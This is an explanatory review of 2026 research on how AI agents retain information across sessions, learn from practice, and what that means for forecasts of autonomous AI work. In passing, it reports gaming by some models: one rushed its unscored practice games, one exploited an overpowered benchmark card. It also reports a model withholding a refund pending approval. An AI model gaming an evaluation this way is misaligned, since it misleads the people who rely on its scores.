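The same holds for much longer tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs from scratch and trained small language models. In some runs, the agent's record filled its allotted space more than 15 times, and each time the scaffold replaced it with a summary. Summarising earlier and more often made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, fell from about 60% to 38% on reproducing research papers.

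The summaries lost information that the scores didn't measure. The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary in a run left out about one of the three, and the tenth left out about two. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 coding sessions with real users, where the summaries left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

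## How do agents fare when later sessions depend on earlier ones?

Long jobs often run over several sessions, and each new session starts with only what the scaffold carries over from earlier ones. An agent that has forgotten something a user said in an earlier conversation can't recover it by reopening a file.

### Recalling a fact and acting on it

Many tests of long-term memory give a model a long text and a question about it, such as which airline a user prefers. The question identifies the information the model has to find. But a user who asks an agent to book a flight may not mention the preference. The agent then has to recognise that an earlier conversation is relevant, find the preference, check that it still holds and choose a flight that fits it.

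A model can fail to use a fact from earlier in a conversation even when that fact is still in its context. *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) used a test called PrefEval, in which a user states a preference and makes a related request ten turns later. With the whole conversation in its context, GPT-4o mini followed the preference only 3.3% of the time. Success rose to 60.5% with Leto, a memory system that adds a short profile of the user to every request. GPT-4o mini is an old model, so the gap may be smaller for newer ones.

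### MemoryArena

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, introduced MemoryArena, a benchmark of 701 tasks. Each task has about seven linked subtasks, which the agent does in order and in separate sessions. The tasks come from four domains:

- **Shopping:** The agent buys six products that have to go together, one per session.
- **Group travel:** Travellers join a trip one at a time, and may ask for a hotel with a better rating than another traveller's.
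- **Web search:** Each session adds a condition that the final answer must meet.
- **Formal reasoning:** The agent works through a chain of results from a maths or physics paper.

Later instructions don't contain enough information to determine the right action. In one shopping task, the agent buys a television in the first session and a compact soundbar in the second. In the third, it has to choose a wall mount. Under that session's rules, a compact soundbar goes with an articulating mount (one on a movable arm) and not with a low-profile one, while a soundbar with Dolby Atmos goes with a low-profile mount. The rules don't specify which soundbar the agent bought.

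GPT-5-mini correctly bought an articulating mount when its context included the full history. In another run, the scaffold searched the history by keyword and gave GPT-5-mini the compatibility rules but not the record of the soundbar purchase. The agent wrote that the soundbar model was unknown, but bought a low-profile mount anyway. Because GPT-5-mini chose correctly with the full history, this was a failure of retention.

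The table shows how often agents completed whole tasks. The GPT-5-mini figures come from the original paper. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Organization*, later tested the open model Qwen3.6-27B and their own memory system, MAGE. A shopping or travel task counts as a success only if every subtask is right, while in the other domains only the final answer counts.

| Agent and memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Maths | Physics |
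|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, full history | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, average of five memory systems | 0% | 0% | 15% | 16% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini, average of four retrieval systems | 0% | 0% | 19% | 23% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, full history | 33% | 5% | 48% | 40% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, average of four memory systems | 17% | 2% | 34% | 42% | 55% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, MAGE | 39% | 15% | 57% | 43% | 65% |

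The models may not be the only reason the two papers' results differ. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026) warns that scores depend on which model judges the answers and that ambiguities in the published benchmark make results harder to reproduce.

Within each paper, most memory systems did no better than giving the agent its full history. The main exception was GPT-5-mini on web searches, where the record of a single subtask can exceed 120,000 tokens. Qwen3.6-27B did better than GPT-5-mini with its full history on these searches, and ordinary memory systems made its results worse.

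Newer models also did poorly. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 40 of the shopping tasks. The only information the models received from earlier sessions was up to three retrieved records. The best memory system raised the share of correct purchases from 24% to 32%, and almost no run got all six purchases right. The system that retrieved the most records produced the smallest gain.

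### Why do agents fail MemoryArena?

The strict scoring accounts for some of the low success rates. With its full history, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 79% of its purchases right. If every purchase were equally hard and errors were independent, it would get all six right about 24% of the time (0.79^6). It did so 12% of the time, perhaps because some purchases were much harder than others or because it overspent the budget for the whole set.

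The travel tasks give more direct evidence about dependence. He and colleagues grouped the travellers' requests by the length of the chain of earlier decisions behind them. An agent with its full history met 48% of requests that depended on no earlier decision, 29% of those that depended on one and 15% of those that depended on a chain of four. The history was complete, and they counted only cases in which the agent had got the earlier decisions right, so neither missing information nor earlier mistakes can explain the drop. The agent may have had trouble finding and combining the relevant decisions, although requests with longer chains may also have been harder in other ways.

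He and colleagues also gave agents the correct results of all earlier subtasks, with short notes on how to do the work. This resembles a restoration test, but the notes gave agents more than the missing results. Success rose by only 1.6 percentage points on shopping, 5 on travel, 5 on web search and 16 on maths. Most failures therefore had a cause other than missing earlier results, though strict scoring could hide a larger improvement on individual purchases.

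The tasks also depend less on earlier sessions than their design suggests. When Chen and Paracha gave GPT-5-mini no memory, it still completed 23% of subtasks on average, compared with 30% with its full history. Without memory, it solved 30% of the physics problems, perhaps by working out the earlier results again.

In shopping tasks, an agent can often succeed by luck. Each session offers five products, three of them compatible with earlier purchases, and the agent might have to buy the highest-rated compatible one. An agent that ignores compatibility and buys the highest-rated of all five will be right 60% of the time if the incompatible products are as likely as the others to have the highest rating (another illustrative calculation).

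### MERIT

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) presents MERIT, a benchmark designed to rule out such lucky successes. Its tasks cover customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In a typical customer support case, a customer agrees on a partial refund with the agent but asks the agent to wait before issuing it. The customer may change the amount in a later session. Later still, the customer asks for the agreed refund without repeating the amount.

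In MERIT, the researcher can set the share of tasks that depend on earlier sessions. Mishra and Mishra made half the tasks dependent and used the other half to check that the agent could do the work at all. For each dependent task, a program confirms that the needed value doesn't appear in the instructions or in the database the agent can search. Even with this check, some agents in early trials appeared to succeed in the final session whatever they did there, because they had already paid a refund before the customer asked for it. MERIT now counts a success only if the agent makes the required change during that session.

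Without memory, GPT-4.1 mini completed none of the dependent tasks in the first round of tests but 83% to 100% of the independent ones. Every kind of memory raised success to between 55% and 100% on tasks that needed a single unchanged fact.

Memory designs differed most clearly on tasks where a fact had changed. The table gives the range of success rates on these tasks for GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 across the three fields.

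| What the agent receives from earlier sessions | Success when a fact has changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–5% |
| The full record | 100% |
| Passages retrieved by similarity to the request | 30–95% |
| A summary, rewritten after each session | 80–100% |
| A list of facts, with new values replacing old ones | 70–100% |

Retrieval did worst because it can return the old refund and the new one together, with nothing to show which is current. The full record keeps them in order, and a rewritten summary or list of facts normally keeps only the latest value. Adding retrieval to the list did worse than the list alone because retrieval brought the old values back.

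Agents often didn't use the right value even when they had it. In 55 tests on changed facts, retrieval gave GPT-4.1 mini the correct latest value, but the model acted on it in only 30. The true number may be a little higher, because a human check found that the scoring program sometimes missed values the agent had reformatted. The model also had trouble combining facts, succeeding only 60% of the time on customer support tasks that needed several unchanged facts, even with the full record.

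### When memory does harm

An outdated memory can lead an agent to take the wrong action with no sign of doubt. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes an agent that books a user's usual airline from memory after the user has switched, even though the current context contains the right answer. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 cases in which new information made an old memory invalid, and found that a model could recognise that the memory was outdated and still not act on the new fact.

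Mishra and Mishra planted outdated records in the agents' memories at rates of 10% and 30%. The largest drop in performance was 25 percentage points, for the combination of retrieval and a list of facts at the 30% rate. It was the only drop that remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Contradictory and irrelevant records had small effects that could have been due to chance.

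These drops are relative to an agent with a clean memory. An agent with no memory fails nearly every dependent task, so giving it even a badly corrupted memory could hardly lower its success rate. But a wrong refund and no refund count equally as failures in that rate, while a company would usually prefer an agent that stops and asks over one that issues a wrong refund.

Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped to ask before acting on a changed fact. On customer support tasks with changed facts, it succeeded only 75% of the time with the full record, while the three models in the table always succeeded. The transcripts show that it quoted the right amount but declined to pay, because the only evidence for the new figure was its own messages repeating what the customer had said. It asked for a supervisor's approval instead. MERIT scores this as a failure, but the model had retained the fact and arguably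 handled it sensibly.

MERIT also measures the cost of memory, including any calls to a model that writes or searches it. It divides the gain in success over an agent without memory by the extra cost. On the simplest customer support tasks, an episode cost about $0.0005 without memory, $0.0007 with the list of facts and $0.0013 with the full record. In each field, the most economical design gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much improvement per extra dollar as the full record. Each case had only about five sessions, and resending the full record would cost more over a longer history.

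### Two results that seem to conflict

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) found that a memory scaffold never helped on long tasks. The study gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks and compared an ordinary scaffold with one that let the agent write notes to itself and showed it all of those notes on every turn. On tasks that would take a person more than half an hour, the memory scaffold lowered partial-credit scores most for Kimi K2.5 (from 0.85 to 0.71) and Mistral 24B (from 0.71 to 0.58).

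Khanal and colleagues report that memory hurt six models and made no real difference to four. But they label a drop of 0.03 as harmful for two models and neutral for another, so the harm is clear for only four of the six. They attribute the harm to overhead, because writing notes used some of the agent's limited steps and rereading them used some of the text it was allowed. Repeating the test with looser limits would test this explanation.

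Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, got better results by adding a second model to manage memory, without changing the agent that does the task. At every step, this memory agent reads the task description and the latest eight messages and updates a bank of notes. It then sends the working agent either a short reminder or nothing.

They tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the working agent, scores rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench. When Opus 4.6 was also the working agent, the gains were only 2.4 and 2.5 percentage points. The Terminal-Bench gain is two extra tasks out of 85, which could easily be chance.

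| | Khanal and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Working agents | Ten open-weight models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Tasks | Software, web research and document processing | Command-line work and customer service |
| Who keeps the notes | The agent, using its own steps | A separate model |
| What the agent sees | All its notes on every turn | A short reminder, when the memory agent sends one |
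| Effect | No gain, and losses of up to 0.14 in partial credit | Gains of 2.4 to 8.3 percentage points in success |

The results don't contradict each other, because the studies differ in their models, tasks and memory designs. The results also consistently suggest that showing an agent all its notes can work less well than showing it a selection. When Wu and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 all the notes at every step, it scored 58.6% on τ²-Bench, compared with 61.2% with selected reminders in the same set of tests. The quality of the memory agent matters as well. An untrained 27-billion-parameter model in that role slightly lowered the average score of the agent it was meant to help, from 0.709 to 0.693, but after training it raised the score to 0.734.

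Neither study gives much evidence about work that runs over several sessions. Khanal and colleagues started every attempt in a fresh workspace, and each of Wu and colleagues' tasks was self-contained. The agent had no previous session to remember, so memory could help only with things it had seen earlier in the same task.

### What does a gain from added memory show?

When memory improves an agent's performance, the task may require earlier information, the agent may have needed a reminder of its instructions, or it may have benefited from extra computation. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparisons that help separate these explanations. An agent with no memory shows what the model can do without it. An agent with its full history shows whether seeing more of the past is enough to produce the gain, and one with the same computing budget as the agent with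 memory shows whether extra computation explains it.

MERIT provides the best evidence that later tasks need information from earlier sessions, because agents without memory almost never complete its dependent tasks. MemoryArena provides weaker evidence because these agents still complete many of its subtasks.

Reminders seem to explain part of the gain on τ²-Bench. In one airline conversation, a customer claimed Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary membership. Without the memory agent, Sonnet 4.5 paid compensation based on the claim. With the memory agent, it received a reminder to rely on verified records, which helped it apply a rule to facts from the same conversation.

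Wu and colleagues also tested a version of the memory agent that kept no notes but could still read the task description and the latest messages, and send advice. Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.8% with this version, compared with 61.2% with notes and 55.0% alone, so most of the average gain did not require stored notes. Notes did help on airline tasks, but they hurt on telecom ones. Some of the average gain may have come from a stronger model advising a weaker one, which would also explain why Opus 4.6 gained so little from its own reminders.

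Extra attempts can also be mistaken for a benefit of memory. In *Enhancing Software Engineering Through Closed-Loop Memory Optimization* (2026), a coding agent without memory solved 39.25% of its tasks on an average attempt and 43% when the best of four attempts counted. A memory system that gets four attempts therefore has to beat 43% to show that its memory helps.

However, more computation isn't always enough. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested one model on the retail part of τ²-Bench. Adding a working memory raised success from 58% to 82%, using 25% more tokens. Another version, which kept a whole library of skills in the context, reached only 66% while using 43% more tokens than the original agent.

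MAGE used 55% fewer tokens on MemoryArena than giving the model its full history, so its gains can't come from processing more text. It summarises each finished part of a task, but it also checks the summary for mistakes and, if it finds one, returns to an earlier point and tries again. Without the checking, Qwen3.6-27B's success on shopping tasks fell from 39% to 33%, about the same as with its full history, so MAGE's advantage there seems to have come from catching errors. On travel tasks, MAGE without checking still succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the full history, so its way of organising earlier work probably helped as well.

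## Do agents get better at a task by doing it?

Learning is a change in performance, so measuring it requires results from before and after the agent gained its experience. An agent can remember its earlier work without learning from it.

Suppose one agent scores 60 out of 100 on both its first and tenth attempts at a job, while another rises from 20 to 50 (illustrative figures). A benchmark that reports only the last score would rank the first agent higher, although only the second has learned. Progress between generations of models can also mislead. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that leading models won more than 90% of their games at the easiest setting of Slay the Spire, a video game about building a deck of cards. Months earlier, leading models could barely win. This compares newer models with older ones, so it doesn't show that any model improved by playing.

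One way to separate what an agent learns from how well it starts is to remove its experience and measure how much worse it does. According to *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), from An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues ran each sequence of tasks twice, once with the agent's memory carried forward and once without, and reported the difference. Agents did better when their earlier work was simply kept in the context than when they used dedicated memory products.

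A learning curve gives more detail than a final score because it plots performance against the amount of practice. In *introducing leapbench*, Pareto's description of its own benchmark, ranking models by the area under the curve instead of the final result changed the top model on 53% of 45 biology tasks. On many of the tasks where the top model changed, the two winners finished within 1% of each other, but the winner by area got there in a median of 7 rounds instead of 15. A high starting point also increases the area, so it measures how soon a model does well, not only how much it learns.

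### Thirty games of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which an agent repeatedly plays Earthborne Rangers, a game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure, so models probably didn't learn much about it in training. It relies on cards and text, so poor vision shouldn't limit their play. People take two to four hours to play the opening section that the benchmark uses, and may need dozens of games to master it.

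The agent plays this section 10 or 30 times. It has the rulebook, a card database and a map, and it can write notes for later games. The agent is told that only the last fifth of the games count towards its score, so a run of 30 leaves 24 games for practice. A perfect score is 21 objectives.

In July 2026, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve with practice. Their scores stayed roughly flat over 30 games, far below an expert human player's 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 only because they started at a higher level.

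Much of the shortfall came from the agents' failure to use a basic tactic. An expert uses few resources to deal with hostile animals and obstacles before pursuing an objective, but the agents often rushed at the objective and took the damage. Fatigue works like damage, except that it removes cards from the player's deck instead of health points, and a day in the game ends when the deck runs out.

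| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

These figures fit a 24-card deck that also loses one card per round to an ordinary draw (24 ÷ 1.6 = 15, for example). An agent that played as carefully as the expert would therefore get almost twice as many rounds to score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fatigue fell sharply in games 21 to 24, but only because it ended its last practice games as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

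The agents also learned little about which deck to use. Players build a deck before each game, and the strongest may allow twice the score of the weakest. Even counting only the broadest choices (four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles), there are 32 types of deck. Depending on the model, agents used the same type in half to all of their practice games. Opus 4.8 tried especially few decks, while GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many. An agent that plays the same deck 24 times has almost no evidence about the others, so it could not have identified the best deck just by taking better notes.

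### Discovering a lesson and applying it

An agent's scores may stay flat because it never works out what it is doing wrong, or because it does but can't act on it. To separate these, Epoch AI gave the agents a strategy guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. This resembles a restoration test, except that it supplies a lesson instead of a lost result. If the agents lacked only the lessons, the guide should have brought them close to the expert's level.

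The guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, depending on the model, compared with the ordinary ten-game runs. So the agents had failed to discover some useful lessons, but most of the gap remained even with the guide, which pointed to trouble applying the advice.

Epoch AI later added a note to the report saying that a better guide, which recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to follow for a high score, had a larger effect. Part of the original shortfall was therefore due to the guide rather than the agents. The new guide may have helped more because the first one left out important lessons, or because the agents had struggled to turn general advice into particular moves. A player told to "keep fatigue low" still has to decide what to do with each hand of cards, but a player following a list of steps has fewer such decisions to make. Mehrotra and colleagues avoided this difficulty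 by restoring missing numbers, which need no interpretation.

The July results had other limits. The expert baseline came from one player's recollection of a near-perfect game. Epoch AI ran each model only a few times and warned that the estimates were noisy and that GPT-5.2 might be about as good as GPT-5.5. The scaffold was simple, although informal trials with Claude Code, Codex and code execution produced no significant gains.

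Scores also depended on the scaffold's settings. Epoch AI's regularly updated benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, compares runs where the scaffold summarised the agent's record at 250,000 tokens with runs where it waited until the context window was nearly full. With the earlier summaries, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. For these models, changing when the scaffold wrote its summaries affected scores about as much as the original strategy guide did.

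An outside auditor, Generality Labs, concluded in July that the benchmark "may measure continual learning" but draws out less of it than it could. Agents left contradictions in their notes and often wrote down irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditor suggested making agents tidy their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it regards organising notes as part of the ability under test. That is reasonable for predicting how an agent will perform with little help, but it means a model with a flat curve might still learn more with a better scaffold.

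### Improvement in later models

At the end of July, Epoch AI began to measure learning more directly. It took an agent's better score from the last two games of a ten-game run and subtracted its better score from a separate two-game run, in which it had to do well immediately. Luck should help both scores equally, since each is the better of two. Epoch AI initially gave each model at least ten runs, but later reduced this to five.

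These learning scores were at first indistinguishable from zero, or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from the longer run in one version of the experiment, and other leading models were gaining two or three.

Epoch AI also replaced its single expert with 15 people of varying experience with the game, 13 of whom stayed in the study. They played through a text interface with nearly the same information as the agents, for up to ten games and 60 hours. The best score was a perfect 21. The human learning scores are not quite comparable with the agents' because they compare each person's first two games with their last two. People knew that their first games wouldn't count, which may have lowered their scores in those games and made their improvement look larger. However, the transcripts showed them making an earnest effort from the start.

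In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it bypass much of the fatigue and travel that the benchmark was meant to test. The best human participant had used the same trick, and earlier models had played the card without realising its potential. The score alone doesn't show whether Astra learned this from practice, because an agent could instead work out the card's value from the database before its first game. The benchmark now bans the card.

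More recent models do improve with practice. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first to improve substantially over ten games. Opus 5.5 may be missing from this list because its earlier gain came from one experimental setting. The July finding therefore describes the models of mid-2026, not a lasting limit on language models. It is less clear how much the newer models would improve with more games. Epoch AI stopped running 18-game sequences in September because the extra practice had done little for the models available then.

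### Twelve hours of feedback

A week after Epoch's first report, ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) reported an apparently opposite result. Agents kept improving when given at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. The tasks include scientific analysis, large software projects, optimisation problems like scheduling, office work, formal proofs and games. Human experts would need an average of 57 hours per task.

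For feedback, agents could run their own tests as often as they liked and submit their work to a separate judge, which checked it against hidden cases and returned scores or comments. The software also scored the work at regular intervals without telling the agent, so the researchers could track progress between submissions. Five models each attempted every task three times.

| Model | Average score after 2 hours | Average score after 12 hours |
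|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 |

On single tasks, progress was uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all 134 tasks, it closely followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

- S(t) is the best score so far after t hours.
- S_max is the level at which the curve flattens out.
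- t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half that level.
- β is the steepness of the curve.

The fit was close for every model (R² of at least 0.997), and a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the run to within about a point. *EdgeBench* explains the curve's shape by assuming that solving one part of a task makes neighbouring parts easier. The rate of progress then depends on both how much the agent has solved and how much remains. If x is the share solved, it grows at a rate of βx(1 − x) on a logarithmic time scale, which is highest when the task is half done.

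That would be a kind of learning, but the fit is weak evidence for it. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the original fit. One of them was a Weibull curve, which involves no assumption that solved parts help with unsolved ones. Several different processes could produce nearly the same averages, as with the curves for METR's data.

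Newer models also improved faster. *EdgeBench* compared models on 18 tasks where their first attempts were similarly poor, averaging about 7 points, and measured how much each gained in two hours. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, gained roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, from September 2025, and the overall trend implied a doubling about every three months. A larger share of the later models' submissions were improvements, so they weren't just submitting more often.

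Matching models by the quality of their first attempts removes the most obvious advantage of knowing more beforehand, but not all of it. Two models may make equally poor first attempts even though one already knows several better methods to try next. Its faster progress would then come partly from training rather than from anything it learned during the run.

### Learning or searching?

A best-so-far score can rise without any learning. Imagine an agent with a 10% chance of finding a good solution on each attempt, whatever happened before. It will have found one 47% of the time after six attempts and 88% of the time after 20. Its curve will climb steadily, yet its 21st attempt will be no better than its first. (This is another illustrative calculation.)

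*EdgeBench* used 17 tasks to test whether Opus 4.8 improves during long runs only because it has more chances to get lucky. The agent either worked continuously for 12 hours or made six separate two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time and keeping only the best result. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1, so repeated luck doesn't explain all of the improvement.

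The extra 6.9 points don't all come from learning either, because the continuous agent kept its files as well as its experience. If it had written half a program in the first two hours, it could write the other half in the next two, while the restarted agent had to begin the program again. The comparison shows that earlier work helped, but not how much of the gain came from the unfinished product and how much from what the agent had learned by making it.

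A longer context window also helped. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000 after two hours, but only 4.4 points higher after 12 hours. If the larger window had mainly helped the agent build on its growing experience, the lead should have widened.

One run shows how learning and searching can mix. A GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational-wave detection from the raw data. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 raised its best score by a tenth of a point or more. The judge's separate scores for each part showed that the motion of the two black holes was the weakest part. The agent concentrated on its estimate of their masses, and 17 submissions in one hour raised that part's score from 64 to 89. The overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 during the run.

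The agent clearly used feedback to decide where to look. Within that area, it may have understood why one estimate was better than another, or it may have adjusted the numbers until the score went up. Testing it on a second gravitational-wave signal, which *EdgeBench* doesn't do, would help show which happened. An agent that had learned how to do the analysis should start with a higher score or need fewer submissions, while one that had only tuned its numbers to the first signal should gain much less.

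The two benchmarks' results are therefore more consistent than they first appear. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which were tested on both, gained about 12 points between the second and twelfth hours of ByteDance's tasks but did not improve over 30 games of Earthborne Rangers in EBR-bench. On ByteDance's tasks, an agent keeps improving one piece of work, gets a judge's verdict on it and always keeps credit for its best version. In Earthborne Rangers, every game starts afresh, and the agent has to discover which achievements count as objectives. Earlier games can help only through what the agent remembers or has written down, and a lucky practice game adds nothing to its score. EBR-bench is the stricter test of whether experience makes an agent better at a task, while ByteDance's benchmark is closer to a long project, where much of the progress is saved in the work itself.

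Older evidence suggested that people gained more from extra time than agents did. In METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts on machine learning research problems when both had two hours. With eight hours each, people scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 they scored twice as high. The researchers split the agents' time into several attempts and counted the best, so the agents' gains came partly from repeated sampling. The result predates the models on either 2026 benchmark, and ByteDance didn't measure how people's scores rise with time, so its results don't show whether the gap has closed.

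ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* counts actions instead of hours. It reports how many moves the model needed in small games whose rules it had to work out for itself. On the levels it completed, Astra generally needed fewer moves than the human baseline. This is good evidence that a recent model can learn a lot from little experience, though a model that guesses the rules well from the start will also need few moves.

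Lessons may also stop being useful when working conditions change. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* gives agents new tools, skills and specialist helpers in stages, and finds that earlier experience helps them inconsistently. Agents could also get worse at tasks they had previously solved just because they had more options, even in runs where they carried no experience forward. Falling scores can therefore result from a more confusing set of tools, even if the agent remembers its earlier lessons.

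## How does the answer change forecasts of autonomous AI work?

If agents failed long tasks only because they sometimes got a step wrong, a forecaster could estimate how much work they could soon do alone from just the current error rate and how fast it was falling. But if agents also fail because they lose earlier results or learn too little from them, a falling error rate will help less as jobs get longer.

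### The case for extending the trend

Halving a constant error rate doubles the time horizon, so the horizon grows exponentially if developers halve the rate at regular intervals. METR's latest trend is a doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. At that pace, a horizon of one working week would grow to about ten working weeks after one year and about two years of work after the second.

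A plausible reason error rates fall so steadily is that training on similar work reduces the share of difficulties an agent can't handle. Longer tasks usually involve more separate difficulties, so the agent can complete longer tasks as that share falls. Suppose the share is inversely proportional to the amount of relevant training. If, for illustration, developers increase that training tenfold a year, the horizon also grows tenfold a year, while a fourfold increase doubles it every six months. The trend would then last only as long as developers could keep increasing the training at the same rate.

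*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a response to METR's January 2026 update, predicted a slowdown of this kind in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. At the time, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. METR's November figure still implies tenfold growth, so the slowdown has yet to appear.

Progress may also be uneven across fields. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and maths, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Error rates could therefore keep halving in software while falling much more slowly in other work.

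### Two forecasts from 2026

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. In March, Cotra raised the estimate to more than 100 hours for software tasks like those in METR's suite. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved most of the longest tasks at least once. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

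The measured horizon is so far between the two forecasts. A working week is about 40 hours, which is at the top of Cotra's January range but well below 100 hours. The comparison is rough, because METR has changed its tasks since March and Cotra doubted that anyone could measure such long horizons by the end of the year.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all of AI research and development, from ideas to implementation, by the end of 2026. Cotra thought this was far less likely than a 100-hour horizon because research also needs judgment and creativity, and AI systems still seemed worse than people at both.

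In November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the very rapid progress scenario AI 2027, published a bolder forecast. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The update defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, the group's most bullish member had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

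The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In their own model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%, even with the most aggressive settings.

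They then extended several trends separately:

- Extending the recent pace of improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- Extending what staff say about their own productivity gains gives mid-2028.

None of these extrapolations uses time horizons directly, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group once called METR's suite the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Measures taken inside a company have an advantage here, because if Anthropic's agents lose track of earlier work, that already slows the research METR measured. But the work that AI has not yet taken over may depend more on knowledge built up over months. If so, the trends would be too optimistic about replacing the last human researchers.

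### The case that long jobs need more than reliability

Cotra also gives the opposing argument. Even projects with careful written records benefit from people who understand the whole project, and much of that understanding never gets into the task tracker. Cotra therefore thinks agents working only from records probably won't be able to manage every large project.

METR's contractors were slower than the code's maintainers, which gives this argument some weight because it suggests that knowing a code base can help far more than a modest gain in reliability. An agent that can't carry that knowledge from one session to the next is slowed down in the same way each time.

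In MemoryArena's linked tasks, agents planning travel did much worse on requests that depended on a long chain of earlier decisions, even when they could see the whole history. If each month of a project lengthens these chains, an agent could get steadily worse at the later work without becoming less careful.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus criticizes forecasts like these over reliability. He argues that success half the time is a low bar, and that there are no data showing how the curves look at 95% or 99%. He also thinks that much of the recent progress came from tools around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that check answers, and not from larger models. That would be a reason to doubt that larger models will keep the trend going. It would also mean that developers can fix some weaknesses, perhaps including poor retention, without changing the model.

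### Can notes and division of labour fill the gap?

Better scaffolds could supply much of what an agent forgets. Coding agents can reopen their files, and leading models have performed well even when their records were summarised many times during a long run. The newest models also improved substantially with practice in EBR-bench, so we can no longer safely assume that agents can't learn within a task.

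Very long projects may also need less memory than their length suggests. Cotra points out that several people couldn't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each action depends on everything before it. A day's work is a little easier to split. A month's work often benefits from a written design and separate pieces, and people nearly always break a project of several years into smaller milestones. Cotra suggests that many big software projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

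If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size. Some agents would manage the project and assign pieces of it to others, who would do the work and keep records. Agents are cheap to run and don't tire of routine work, so they could keep far more detailed records than human teams do.

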